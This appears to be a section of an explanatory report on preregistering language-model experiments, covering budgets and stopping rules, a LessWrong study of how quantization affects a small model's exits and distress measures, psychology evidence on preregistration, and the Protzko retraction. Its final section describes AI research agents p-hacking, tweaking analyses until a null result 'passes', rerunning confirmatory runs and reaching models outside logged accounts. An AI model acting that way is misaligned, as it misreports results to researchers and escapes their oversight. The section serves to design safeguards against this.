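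The $4 for a checked scenario also depends mostly on earlier choices. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of about $0.60 for a model to audit one test question. Paying people to judge the claims flagged by a validator cost about $540 for 200 scenarios, or $2.70 each. The remaining $0.70 pays for the model judges in the realism review. The $4 excludes her own time. If she drops a fifth of her drafts, each remaining scenario costs $5.

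A plan that spends the whole $600 leaves no money for unexpected costs. If she holds back about a tenth, she can afford 98 scenarios instead of 109, and the minimum detectable effect rises only from 0.048 to 0.051.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked scenarios | 98 at $4 | $392 |
| Tokens the model reads | 3.3 million at $3 per million | $10 |
| Tokens the model writes, mostly reasoning | 6.5 million at $15 per million | $98 |
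| Judge calls | 7,252 transcripts | $30 |
| Retries after technical failures | 5% of all calls | $7 |
| Reserve | What remains | $63 |

Discounts for repeated prompts would save her little, because reading costs only $10. The largest uncertainty is the length of the reasoning, which can vary a lot even for one model. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Kimi K3's writing cost $0.108 per episode with one set of surrounding software and $0.369 with another.

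If she turned reasoning off and had a program read the answers, the cheaper runs would raise the best k to about 137 and lower the standard error to about 0.014, assuming B and W stayed the same. The improvement would be limited because each scenario would still cost $4.

Published costs are often incomplete. *DISCERN* (2026) estimates $118.55 for running GLM-5.3 on 203 scientific tasks at list prices, but leaves out reviewer calls, preliminary checks and abandoned attempts. *BABA-Bench* (2026) puts 141 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro at about $202 and notes that this is an estimate, not an invoiced amount. A researcher should therefore compare her own estimate with the provider's bill after the pilot.

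Experiments in which a model works through many steps cost far more than hers. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that some models cost thousands. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of computer use, ran each model only once, following an earlier version whose runs cost up to thousands of dollars per model. One run per task is sensible when hundreds of tasks already exist and runs are expensive. A preference experiment built on such tasks would have a high r, and the formula would also give few repeats.

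### When the money runs out

Suppose the model writes 2,700 tokens per run in the main experiment instead of 900. A pair of runs then costs about $0.10, and she runs out of money after 55% of the pairs, even with the reserve. The order in which she ran the scenarios determines which data she has by then.

If her program finished each scenario before starting the next, she has 54 complete scenarios and no data on the other 44. If the file began with office tasks and ended with medical ones, her result mostly describes office tasks. If the true effect were 0.08 in the first half of the file and 0.02 in the second, she would report an effect close to 0.08, although the average is 0.05. Shuffling the file before the run would remove this bias, but the standard error would still be 0.025. If she had run every plain version first, she would have hardly any data on the versions with the sentence.

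It is better to run one pair for every scenario before starting the next pass. When the money ran out, she would then have 20 repeats of all 98 scenarios, with a standard error of 0.020 and no subject missing.

Saving money during the run can also bias the result. Suppose she lowers the limit on answer length, and the model reasons longer when it reads the added sentence. If the new limit cuts off 10% of the runs with the sentence and 2% of those without it, and half of the cut-off runs in each group would have ended in B, D falls by 0.04, which is most of the effect she is looking for.

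She may also be tempted to look at D before deciding whether to find more money. If she pays for another 50 scenarios when the result is promising and stops when it isn't, she is taking an unplanned second look, with the same inflated rate of false positives. Her registration can prevent this with a rule that depends on money and not on results:

> A program shuffles the 98 scenarios and runs one pair for each before it begins the next pass. It stops after 37 passes, or earlier if the next pass could take total spending above $600. Until it stops, it shows us spending, token counts and technical failures, but no choices. We will not change the length limit or add money after the first pass. If the program completes fewer than ten passes, we will report the results as exploratory.

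Runs in which the model chooses B could still cost more, if it reasons longer before making that choice. But the rule keeps only whole passes, so both versions of every scenario get the same number of runs, and any effect on D should be negligible.

A researcher who wants to watch the results as they arrive needs a different kind of test. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes anytime-valid tests, which keep the false-positive rate below a chosen level whenever the researcher stops. One way to build such a test is with imaginary bets. The researcher starts with $1 and, before each new result, stakes part of her money against the claim that there is no effect. If there is no effect, none of the bets is favourable, and the chance that her money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. So if it does reach $20, she can declare an effect at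 the 5% level, even if she stopped because her budget ran out. However, she will usually need more data to detect the same effect than she would with a fixed-size test.

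## What happened in a study that was registered and amended in public?

In August 2026 an independent researcher began a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum, about whether quantization changes how a language model responds to unpleasant conversations. Quantization means storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision so it can run on cheaper hardware. Developers often test a model at full precision, while the public uses a compressed copy. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that compressed models still passed refusal and multiple-choice tests, but about a quarter of their answers to open questions contained unprompted stereotypes. Whether stronger compression appeared to make this worse depended on which model judged the answers.

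The LessWrong series published its plan, data, mistakes and changes to the plan, so readers can follow what registration did and didn't prevent. The series is weak evidence about welfare. It mainly concerns one small model, and its author built the first version of the software in two or three days, largely with AI-written code. The measures record exits, distressed wording and related internal states, and nobody knows whether any of these reflects an experience.

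### The registered plan

The author posted the registration on 10 August, before running Study 1. The subject was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in its original 16-bit form and in copies with each weight rounded to 8, 4 or 3 bits. In the exit test, the model faced 154 scenarios of graded intensity and could use a tool to end the conversation. A second model sorted the exits by reason, and the study counted only those due to refusal or aversion, not those where the task was finished or impossible. In the distress test, a user rejected the model's work six times in a row in each of 60 scenarios, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for frustration, self-deprecation and stability of tone. The author ran every scenario ten times at each precision.

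The only primary endpoint was the average change in exit rate relative to the 16-bit model. The secondary endpoints were the changes in frustration and in how much the scores varied between repeats. The author noted that the distress test was too small to detect modest shifts. The registered minimum detectable effect for the exit rate was 0.127, or about 13 percentage points. This allowed for a Holm correction, which with three comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged.

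Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a rough check on that figure. They bound the minimum detectable effect for a compressed and an uncompressed model on the same m questions by

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(ρ/m)

where ρ is the share of questions on which the two versions disagree. If they disagreed on a third of 154 questions, the bound would be 0.13. It assumes one answer per question, so an experiment with ten repeats should do better than that.

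The author also set a rule for copies that compression had broken, since a judge might mistake garbled text for distress. A copy counted as degraded if more than 10% of its outputs were invalid, or if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was over 1.5 times the original's. The author would report results from degraded copies separately and base no main claim on them.

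### A null result with changes underneath

The 3-bit copy failed on both counts. Its perplexity was 511, compared with 18 for the original, and about a third of its outputs were invalid. In the other two copies the exit rate hardly changed, falling by 0.011 at 8 bits (corrected p = 0.62) and by 0.004 at 4 bits (corrected p = 0.91).

Other measures did change at 4 bits. Frustration rose by 0.90 points (p = 0.0004), and the scores varied more between repeats (p = 0.007). In the corrected analysis, 31.8% of scenarios also flipped, meaning that the model exited in more than half the repeats at one precision but not at the other. Randomness alone would have flipped 12.6%. The scenarios flipped in both directions, so the average stayed flat.

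The registered ranking put the exit rate first, so the author reported a null result and called the rise in frustration suggestive. Without that ranking, the author could have announced that compression makes a model more frustrated and mentioned the exit rate in passing. The author had also registered a two-sided prediction, that frustration would change in either direction, and so labelled the claim of an increase exploratory.

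The ranking gave less guidance on the flips. They had their own hypothesis and test, but the author hadn't said whether these were primary or secondary, so readers have to decide how much weight to give a striking result.

### Faults found after the first results

The null result for Qwen3-4B surprised the author, who began to doubt the experiment. Such doubts can lead to specification search, but the author kept the null result and put the new work in a separate branch, which could be used to test the instrument but not to support claims about welfare.

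The branch began with a change to the control. The registered control was a second model, SmolLM3-3B, which earlier work had found unusually easy to attack after one kind of compression, AWQ. The author had planned to run it at the same four precisions as Qwen. On 12 August, already knowing the main result, the author replaced that plan with a comparison of the 16-bit model and two 4-bit copies, one made by simple rounding and one by AWQ.

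The next day the validity screen rejected all three versions, including the uncompressed one. In the distress test the user repeats the same rejection word for word, and SmolLM3 had reasonably repeated its answer. The screen classified this as a model stuck in a loop. The corrected rule counts a loop only when the model gives the same answer to at least three different messages. The fault was easy to notice because it also affected the uncompressed model. If it had affected only the 4-bit copies, it might have been mistaken for damage from compression.

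With the screen repaired, SmolLM3 showed a 0.061 rise in exit rate under simple rounding (p = 0.0004) and no detectable change under AWQ. The software could therefore detect a change less than half as large as the registered minimum. The small p-value implies that, for this model at least, the test could detect changes of about 0.05.

The author then had language models compare the registration with the analysis code and found several mismatches. The table lists the main ones, all of which the author resolved after seeing data.

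| Mismatch or gap | What the author did | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The analysis used 162 exit scenarios, including harmless controls | Went back to the registered 154 | The exit result stayed null |
| The code counted flips from a judge's labels, not from use of the exit tool | Recalculated as registered | Flips at 4 bits rose from 22.2% to 31.8% |
| The code kept invalid answers that the registration excluded | Changed the registration to match the code | At most 2% of answers in the copies that passed the screen |
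| Nobody measured SmolLM3's perplexity | Disclosed it and required the measurement in future | The control met only half the registered rule |
| The registration didn't specify a one-sided trend test, or whether excluded copies counted in the Holm correction | Chose a one-sided test and left excluded copies out | The author reports both readings where the choice could matter |

The first two corrections changed the code to match the plan, but the third changed the plan to match the code. That warrants more caution, because an author who is free to do this can make any deviation look planned. Here the deviation affected few answers, and the amendment describes it openly. Leaving the excluded 3-bit copy out of the correction for multiple comparisons also makes the p-values smaller. With all three comparisons included, the p-value for variation between repeats would be about 0.01 instead of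 0.007.

The corrections changed none of the confirmatory conclusions. That is reassuring, but the primary p-value was 0.91, and almost any correction would have left it non-significant. If it had been 0.04, the same corrections could have determined whether the result was significant.

The author eventually stopped using SmolLM3 to test the instrument. The study was meant to find out how compression changes a model's exits, so nobody knew what change to expect. If SmolLM3's exits hadn't changed, the author couldn't have told whether the instrument was insensitive or the model was unaffected. The later checks used material with a known answer.

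### Testing the judge on planted transcripts

The author wrote 45 transcripts at known levels of distress and gave them to the main judge, Qwen3-30B. For frustration, it ranked the levels correctly, with average scores of 0, 2, 6, 8 and 10. For self-deprecation, the averages were 0, 0, 6, 7.7 and 10, so the judge failed to detect only the mildest level. For stability of tone, it gave every transcript a 10, including those in which the model's manner collapsed completely. The author concluded that the judge was rating how emotional the text was instead of whether its style held steady. Tone was already listed as exploratory in the registration and remained so.

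The judge's perfect ranking of five cases does not show that it can reliably measure a difference as small as the effect in Study 1. The planted levels for frustration were at least two points apart on the judge's scale, while the effect was 0.90. On real transcripts, the judge's frustration scores correlated at only 0.585 with those of the reference judge, Claude Opus 5.

Claude Opus 5 also drafted the exit scenarios, as the author disclosed in the registration. Its scoring could have the same blind spots as its scenarios, but it rescored only a sample of the results. Qwen models did the main scoring and sorted the exits. The subject was also a Qwen model, so the judges could be biased towards it. The author argues that this bias would be nearly the same for the compressed and uncompressed copies and would mostly cancel out. It would not cancel if compression changed a feature of the writing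 that the judges respond to, such as length.

Next the author looked for a model that should score high for frustration. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* cites work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which Gemma 3 acted increasingly frustrated as users kept rejecting its answers. In the author's test, Gemma-3-12B averaged 6.75 for frustration, compared with 1.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.46 for SmolLM3. The author describes the gap as about nine times a "pre-stated" minimum of 0.60, but concedes in a footnote that there is no proof the threshold came first, because it entered the repository in the same commit as the results. The order matters little here, since a threshold of 5 would have given the same verdict. The check shows that the judge detects a large difference between models, though the author notes that it may miss a small one.

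On 15 August the author registered two additional endpoints that need no judge: the rate of invalid outputs, and the rate at which a model gives the same answer three or more times to an identical message. Both rates had risen in SmolLM3's AWQ copy, by 1.5 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. Because the author had devised the measures from those data, the rises are only descriptive under the amendment, and the endpoints are confirmatory only for later studies.

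### Tuning a harsher test

In Study 2, the author tested whether compression changes a model's internal states even where its behaviour looks the same. The author computed a distress direction from text that does and doesn't express distress, using much the same method that Heidari and colleagues used for evaluation awareness. A second direction separated the model's usual assistant character from other characters. The author also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the internal states whether the model will exit or how frustrated the judge will find it.

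The draft plan required the distress direction to correlate with the judge's frustration scores from Study 1, but the two did not correlate. The author blamed the data, since 75.5% of the uncompressed model's scores were exactly zero, and instead required the direction to rank planted transcripts correctly, which it did. The author also wrote a new distress test in which the user's rejections escalate.

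The author fixed five targets before the first pilot and tuned the test on the 16-bit model alone, to keep revisions from favouring an effect of compression. The author ran no compressed copy until the test was final. The first pilot missed two targets. The author traced this to two scripts, one that provoked no reaction and another that provoked self-blame instead of frustration. The author revised both, and the second pilot passed.

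| Measure of the frustration scores | Target | Second pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of exactly zero | At most 50% | 27.3% |
| Scores of 3 or more | At least 35% | 64.0% |
| Scores in the top third of the scale | At least 10% | 10.7% |
| Scores in the bottom third | At least 20% | 69.7% |
| Median of the scenario averages | Above 1.0 | 3.10 |

The test only just met the third target. The second and fourth rows imply that at least a third of the scores lay between 3 and 3.33, so the judge was probably giving many 3s. But the targets concerned only the spread of scores in one version of the model, so meeting them couldn't bias the study toward finding a difference between versions. The main run then collected new answers at every precision, including 16 bits.

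The new test also cast doubt on the author's reason for dropping the original requirement, since the low scores in Study 1 were evidently not the only cause of the distress direction's failure. The scores now varied widely, but the direction's correlation with frustration was still about −0.05. Its correlation with the higher of the frustration and self-deprecation scores was 0.51. The author disclosed both figures before the main run and reinterpreted the direction as a measure of negative emotion in general, which is a fair amendment.

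### Predictions and outcomes in Study 2

The author reports that the main run followed the registration without deviations, and that the analysis code was finished before any data existed. The primary endpoint used identical text for every copy. If compression had damaged the internal patterns behind exits or distress, the probes would have become less accurate on the compressed copies. For distress, the author compared the drop in accuracy with that of a control probe trained on the task's topic.

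| Registered prediction | Result at 8 and 4 bits | Author's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The probes lose accuracy (primary) | Changes from −0.001 to +0.010, none significant | Null |
| Internal states shift along the two directions | At 4 bits, +0.53 towards distress (p = 0.031) and 0.80 away from the assistant character (p = 0.0002) | Supported at 4 bits |
| Effects grow as precision falls | Significant trend in 3 of 7 tests | Supported for those three |
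| Scores vary more between repeats | No significant change | Falsified |
| Internal states change without behaviour, or the reverse | No pair of measures met the rule | Not supported |

The author later found that earlier research had largely predicted the null result for the probes. As in Study 1, only secondary results changed. This time the author was less cautious and based the main conclusion on them: at 4 bits, after the same harsh treatment, the model's internal states look more like those that accompany distress. This has some justification, because frustration rose again on fresh data, by 1.36 points. But the author corrected the p-values separately for each measure. A Holm correction across frustration and the two directions would raise the p-value of 0.031 to about 0.06.

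The registration required a second calculation of the rise in frustration, adjusted for the length and repetitiveness of the replies. The effect held up in Study 1, but in Study 2 it shrank to 0.61 and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). The judge may have been scoring long-windedness as frustration, or the model may express frustration by writing at length, in which case the adjustment removes part of a real effect. The author read six examples and found the extra text full of self-criticism, but presents this as an impression. Three of the six were the scenarios with the largest increases.

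"Falsified" is too strong for the fourth prediction, because the author's equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore, couldn't rule out a meaningful change in variation between repeats. Study 2 also didn't retest the flips, the most striking sign of instability in Study 1. It replayed the old conversations without collecting new exit choices, so the flips remain a single result from one model.

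The equivalence tests also had a questionable margin. For the last prediction, a measure counted as unchanged if its effect was reliably smaller than its minimum detectable effect, which was 0.127 for the exit rate. The author set this margin after Study 1 and disclosed that the exit result already met it. But a small, imprecise study has a large minimum detectable effect, so this rule gives it a generous margin. Basing the margin on the smallest change that matters would avoid this problem.

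### A test less sensitive than planned

The author calls the shift of 0.53 towards distress 2.7 times the smallest shift the study could detect, which the registration gave as 0.194. An effect that large should have a p-value far below 0.001. The reported p-value of 0.031 implies a standard error of about 0.22, and therefore a minimum detectable effect of about 0.6. At 8 bits the reported figures fit the plan reasonably well, so the extra uncertainty arose at 4 bits.

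This is probably because the author estimated the spread from the 16-bit model alone. Those runs measure how much the answers vary by chance (W in the budget formula), but not how unequally the scenarios respond to compression (B), because they include no compressed copy. Using only the 16-bit model protected the tuning from bias but made the planned precision too optimistic. A pilot that runs both versions while hiding D, as in the two-task example, avoids this problem. For the LessWrong study, a 95% interval for the shift would run from about 0.1 to 1.0, so the size of the shift is very uncertain even if its direction is right.

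After the registered analysis, the author added a check and labelled it as unregistered. When all copies were given the same text, generated by the 16-bit model, the 4-bit copy's shift towards distress was 0.138, about a quarter of its shift in conversations it had generated itself. Shifts along random directions were similar in size to the 0.138. The shift in its own conversations was about six times the average along those random directions. The author suggests that compression disturbs the model slightly in many ways, and that a specific drift towards distress builds up as the model processes its own replies. Both studies used the same small model, so the idea needs testing on other models.

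The series also has an ethical problem that a more cautious design could not remove, since the author had to provoke apparent distress to measure it. In the Study 2 registration, the author estimated that replaying old conversations and generating new ones would raise the number of distressing episodes nearly fivefold. The author corrected this to almost sixfold in the results post, because the estimate had left out some replays.

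In a comment on *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a post about pushing a model's internal states towards expecting an automated grader, the author listed the questions for a third study. One was whether pushing the uncompressed model along the same directions, by the amounts compression had produced, would reproduce the change in behaviour. According to the title the author later gave Study 3, the pushing changed the internal states but had no detectable effect on behaviour. This is evidence against the internal shift causing the frustrated replies, but its strength depends on how small an effect the study could have detected.

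## Does preregistration make results more reliable?

In Study 1 of the LessWrong series, preregistration kept a secondary result from being presented as the main one. One case can't show whether preregistration makes results more reliable in general, that is, whether it raises the share of reported effects that are real. The best evidence comes from research on people, mostly in psychology, and it is weaker than some later citations suggest.

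### Positive results in Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the hypotheses and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compares 71 psychology articles in this format with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

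A rate of 96% is hard to explain without some kind of selection. If a share π of the tested hypotheses is true, the expected share of positive results is

π × power + (1 − π) × α

where α is the false-positive rate, usually 5%. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need 96% power to reach 96%, and psychologists' samples have often been too small for that. (The count treated partial support as positive, which may explain some of the excess.)

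Researchers may have searched for an analysis that worked, or they and the journals may have left disappointing studies unpublished. Registered Reports guard against both, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from fixing the analysis plan in advance. The two kinds of article may also test different hypotheses, since a promise of publication is most valuable to researchers who fear a null result. The formula gives 42.5% if half the hypotheses are true and the studies have 80% power, and about 44% if four-fifths are true and power is only 54%. A reader can't tell from the 44% which pair of assumptions is closer to the truth.

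If the two-task researcher only posts her plan on OSF, no journal has promised to publish her results, so she can't expect the same benefit.

### Ordinary preregistration

*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) compares 900 randomly drawn unregistered articles with 93 preregistered ones, only 16 of which were explicitly Registered Reports. Among articles whose main effect could be converted to a correlation, the median was 0.36 for the unregistered articles and 0.16 for the preregistered ones.

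They attribute the gap to biases in how researchers analyse, report and publish results, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Just over half of the preregistered studies were replications. Selection has probably inflated many of the published effects that people try to replicate, so a replication will tend to find a smaller effect whether or not it is preregistered. The preregistered studies also compared separate groups of people more often (71% against 43%), and this design gave smaller correlations in both samples. Among studies that tested the same people under every condition, the median was 0.31 with preregistration and 0.38 without, a gap of only 0.07, though just 26 preregistered effects were of this type. The two-task experiment resembles these studies because it gives both versions of each scenario to the same model.

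A later comparison removed several of these differences by leaving out Registered Reports and pairing each of 193 preregistered psychology studies with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The researchers had predicted fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies, but neither prediction was confirmed. About 69% of results were positive in the preregistered group and 68% in the other. The average effect was smaller with preregistration (0.29 against 0.36), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The preregistered studies more often included a power analysis (55% against 23%) and had larger samples (a median of 216 against 116).

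This null result does not rule out a real benefit. The 99% interval for the difference in the share of positive results runs from roughly 13 percentage points lower with preregistration to 11 points higher. Larger samples could also have raised the share of positive results and hidden a fall in false positives, although the result stayed the same when the authors accounted for sample size. They warn that people who choose to preregister may be more conscientious than others, which makes any difference between the groups hard to interpret.

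Vaccaro cites all three comparisons as early evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. The matched comparison doesn't support that claim, and none of the three isolates the effect of preregistration. Isolating it would require randomly assigning researchers to preregister or not, then checking their results against a known answer. That would be slow and expensive in psychology but more feasible with language models, because a researcher can build tasks that have no true effect, as Thomas and colleagues did with the food diaries.

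### Plans that researchers don't follow

These results may be weak partly because a plan limits specification search only if researchers follow it or disclose where they departed from it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the first articles to carry a "Preregistered" badge in *Psychological Science*, which awarded the badge without reviewing the plans. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't identify the final version or because it lacked basic details, such as the statistical analysis. They compared the other 27 with the published studies. Two studies followed their plan completely, one disclosed all its deviations, and 24 had at least one deviation that wasn't fully disclosed.

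Claesen and colleagues counted even trivial discrepancies, such as a study that tested 81 children instead of 80 (its authors disclosed this one), so their count doesn't show that 24 of the 27 results are unreliable. But many undisclosed changes could have altered a result, including changes to the statistical analysis in 13 studies and to the rules for excluding data in 12. The count may also be too low, because Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation when they had reasonable doubt.

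*Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* describes a larger check of 459 preregistrations. More than half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, more than half added a new one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction.

### The Protzko retraction

In November 2023, Nature Human Behaviour published a paper by Protzko and colleagues about 16 findings in social and behavioural science. The paper put the replicability of these findings at 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses, according to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The paper credited practices such as preregistration, large samples and open methods. A co-author was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which runs OSF. The center's *the reforms are working* presented the paper as a sign that even studies of complex social systems can be highly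 rigorous.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer challenge the paper in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They point out that the project set out to study the decline effect, the idea that an effect shrinks as scientists keep studying it, and not replicability. They also point out that the team hadn't preregistered its replicability analyses, although the paper claimed it had. In a passage that *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) quotes, they argue that the design can't support a causal claim about the rigorous practices, because the project had no comparison group of findings produced without them.

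In March 2024, writers for the magazine Spiegeloog looked through the project's public files and found a registered plan for analysing the replications, but none for the claim that rigorous methods had made the findings more replicable.

Jessica (2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*) reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation and found that "original discoveries" sometimes meant effects from the pilots and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory studies. The choice affects the headline figure, because an effect that has already passed a confirmatory test is more likely to replicate than one seen only in a pilot. The paper also claimed that the team had preregistered the pilots, but Jessica could find only a handful of those registrations.

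The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. Its notice lists misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration for the main claim, outcome measures that the authors chose with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted due to lack of it* (Hill, 2024) quotes the authors as "embarrassed by our elementary errors". A commenter on Jessica's post, writing as one of the critics, rejects that account and says that the paper obscured the study's original purpose.

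The retracted paper described analyses as preregistered that the team's registration didn't cover. Two peer reviewers had complained about the missing pilot details, but the journal published the paper anyway. The critics could prove the mismatch only because the project's files were public and dated. The retraction doesn't establish that the 16 findings were false or that preregistration is useless. Readers of a preregistered preference experiment can check for this problem by looking for the line in the registration that matches each main claim.

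### Objections and replies

Horton and colleagues (2023), who study language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments, doubt that preregistration would help such work much. As Vaccaro summarises their argument, preregistration suits traditional experiments, where high costs already discourage specification search. Horton and colleagues write that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". At that rate, a researcher could try 100 specifications in under an hour for $100.

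Vaccaro replies that researchers need the constraint more when searching is easy, because they are more tempted to do it. She compares this with PROSPERO, a widely endorsed registry for systematic reviews, where reanalysing the literature also takes almost no effort. Her reply shows that the problem is worse, but not that registration solves it, and endorsements of PROSPERO aren't evidence that it reduces errors. Horton and colleagues have a good case against a registration that covers a released model and scenarios the researchers have already used, because they can find their result before they register it. Their case is much weaker when the registration commits researchers to scenarios or a model they couldn't have tried.

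Another objection is that researchers can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's template includes a pilot history to address this, which helps when the researcher is honest but does less against someone willing to lie. Scenarios that the researcher has never seen protect against chance findings whether or not the researcher is honest. In Thomas and colleagues' tests, waiting for the next model stopped nearly three-quarters of the false results.

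The psychologist Aba Szollosi and colleagues have called preregistration redundant at best. They argue that a test reveals little about a theory if the theory doesn't clearly imply the prediction, and that registering the prediction doesn't strengthen that connection. *A Quick Fix for the Replication Crisis in Psychology* (2020) adds that nobody would benefit from a flood of badly designed, preregistered studies with null results. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* (2024), Besançon, Nosek and colleagues mostly defend preregistration but concede that it can't replace good theory. Their best-known reply, that a registration is "a plan, not a prison", answers the separate complaint that preregistration stops researchers from changing course.

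The objection about theory correctly identifies a limit of preregistration, but it isn't a reason to abandon it. Writing out her interpretations led the two-task researcher to think of a version that could test the hint explanation, but she could have done that without a registry. A commenter on Jessica's post suggests that preregistration helps indirectly, by making it harder to get impressive results from a poor study and so giving researchers less reason to run one. This is plausible, but it depends on how much journals and colleagues reward null results.

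Vaccaro's remedy for the arbitrariness of any single specification is to register a set of them. This works only if the researcher also fixes the rule for combining the results in advance. Suppose three wordings give D values of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.01. Their average is 0.05, which reaches the two-task researcher's minimum, but a worst-case rule would use −0.01, and the prediction would fail. Vaccaro allows either kind of rule, so a researcher who chose one after seeing the results could choose her verdict. She also chooses which wordings to include, and her conclusion applies only to wordings like those.

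Some machine-learning researchers see shared code as a substitute for registration, because outsiders can cheaply rerun the experiment. Vaccaro convincingly replies that published code lets others reproduce the final specification but doesn't show the ones the researcher abandoned. Outsiders could test alternatives themselves, but reviewers rarely have the time and the costs add up. Code is still useful alongside a registration. In the LessWrong series, comparing the two revealed several mistakes.

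Preregistration need not suppress unexpected discoveries, because researchers can report them as exploratory. Those who dislike significance tests can register an estimate or a forecast instead.

### Alternatives and the errors they address

Researchers have other safeguards against misleading results, and each deals with different errors.

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Error that can remain |
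| --- | --- | --- |
| Preregistration | Changing the prediction or analysis after seeing the confirmatory data | Search before registration; undisclosed deviations |
| Reporting all specifications | Showing only the favourable ones | A fault they all share; a slanted choice of specifications |
| Held-out scenarios | Tuning a prompt to the quirks of particular scenarios | A prompt that hints at the wanted answer in any scenario |
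| Independent replication | Chance findings; search or mistakes by the original team | Faults in any materials the second team copies |
| Registered Report | Unpublished null results; design faults that reviewers can spot | Search before submission |

Reporting all specifications works well when the variation between them is the main finding, as in Vaccaro's anchoring simulation with its 2,430 results. Readers can see the whole spread, but they have to trust that the list is complete.

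Replication can expose an undisclosed search. Suppose a researcher tries 20 independent specifications of an effect that doesn't exist. She has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. If another team reruns the significant specification on new scenarios, it has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the same direction, so a false finding emerges and survives the replication only about 1.6% of the time. When a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, the number with significant results fell from 97 to 36, as Claesen and colleagues note, although the repeat studies may have missed some real effects. However, if a prompt's wording hints at what the user wants, every team that copies it will probably see the same shift, so a second team should write its own prompts as well as its own scenarios.

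Registered Reports are the only option in the table that makes a journal commit to publishing a null result. Their drawback for language-model research is delay. Review of the preregistered articles in the matched comparison took about 258 days on average. Even if reviewing a plan took half that time, a company might replace the model before the experiment began.

Held-out scenarios are probably the best value for the two-task researcher. They cost about $4 each, and if somebody else writes them and withholds them until she has frozen her plan, readers don't have to trust her account of what she tried in the pilot.

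### When an AI agent runs the whole study

AI research agents can now carry out a study from beginning to end. Thomas and colleagues write that such systems frequently p-hack without human direction, citing Luo and colleagues (2025) and Asher and colleagues (2026). Their own experiments didn't include agents, and they give no rates, so their statement is a reason for caution but doesn't measure how common the problem is. The frequency presumably depends on the agent and its instructions. An agent trained to complete tasks might treat a null result like a failed software test and change things until it gets a pass.

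An agent could test many wordings in pilots and register only the best one for little money. With reasoning off, a pair of runs in the two-task experiment costs about $0.003, so a pilot with 20 scenarios and ten pairs per scenario costs $0.60, and 100 wordings would cost $60. If none of the wordings had any average effect and the results were independent, the largest D among the 100 would be about 0.13, given the variances assumed in the budget. The agent could then register that wording with a prediction of 0.13 and fill in every entry of Vaccaro's template.

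A signed statement from the agent would provide very little assurance, because an agent has no career to lose. The researcher has to sign the statement herself, and she can honestly do that only if she knows what the agent did.

A researcher may be able to find out more about a pilot run by an AI agent than about one run by a colleague. If the agent can reach the model only through an account that logs every call, she can publish a complete list of the wordings it tried without relying on anyone's memory. The log is incomplete if the agent has another way to reach the model, such as a second account or a downloaded copy.

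A freeze protects the result only if the agent can't access the confirmatory data beforehand. The researcher could let the agent develop the prompts and analysis code on 20 scenarios and then freeze both. An ordinary program would then run them on 98 scenarios the agent has never seen and release the answers only after computing D. If the agent controlled the confirmatory run, it could repeat the run after a disappointing result without changing the frozen file, so the hash would still match.

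A researcher can also conduct a specification search by running many agents. Suppose she gives the same question to 20 agents, and each one registers a single analysis and follows it. If there is no effect and their results are independent, the chance that at least one agent reports a significant effect is again 64%. She could publish that agent's study alone, and its registration would be genuine. To prevent this, she has to file her own registration before she starts any agents, stating how many she will run and how she will combine their results.
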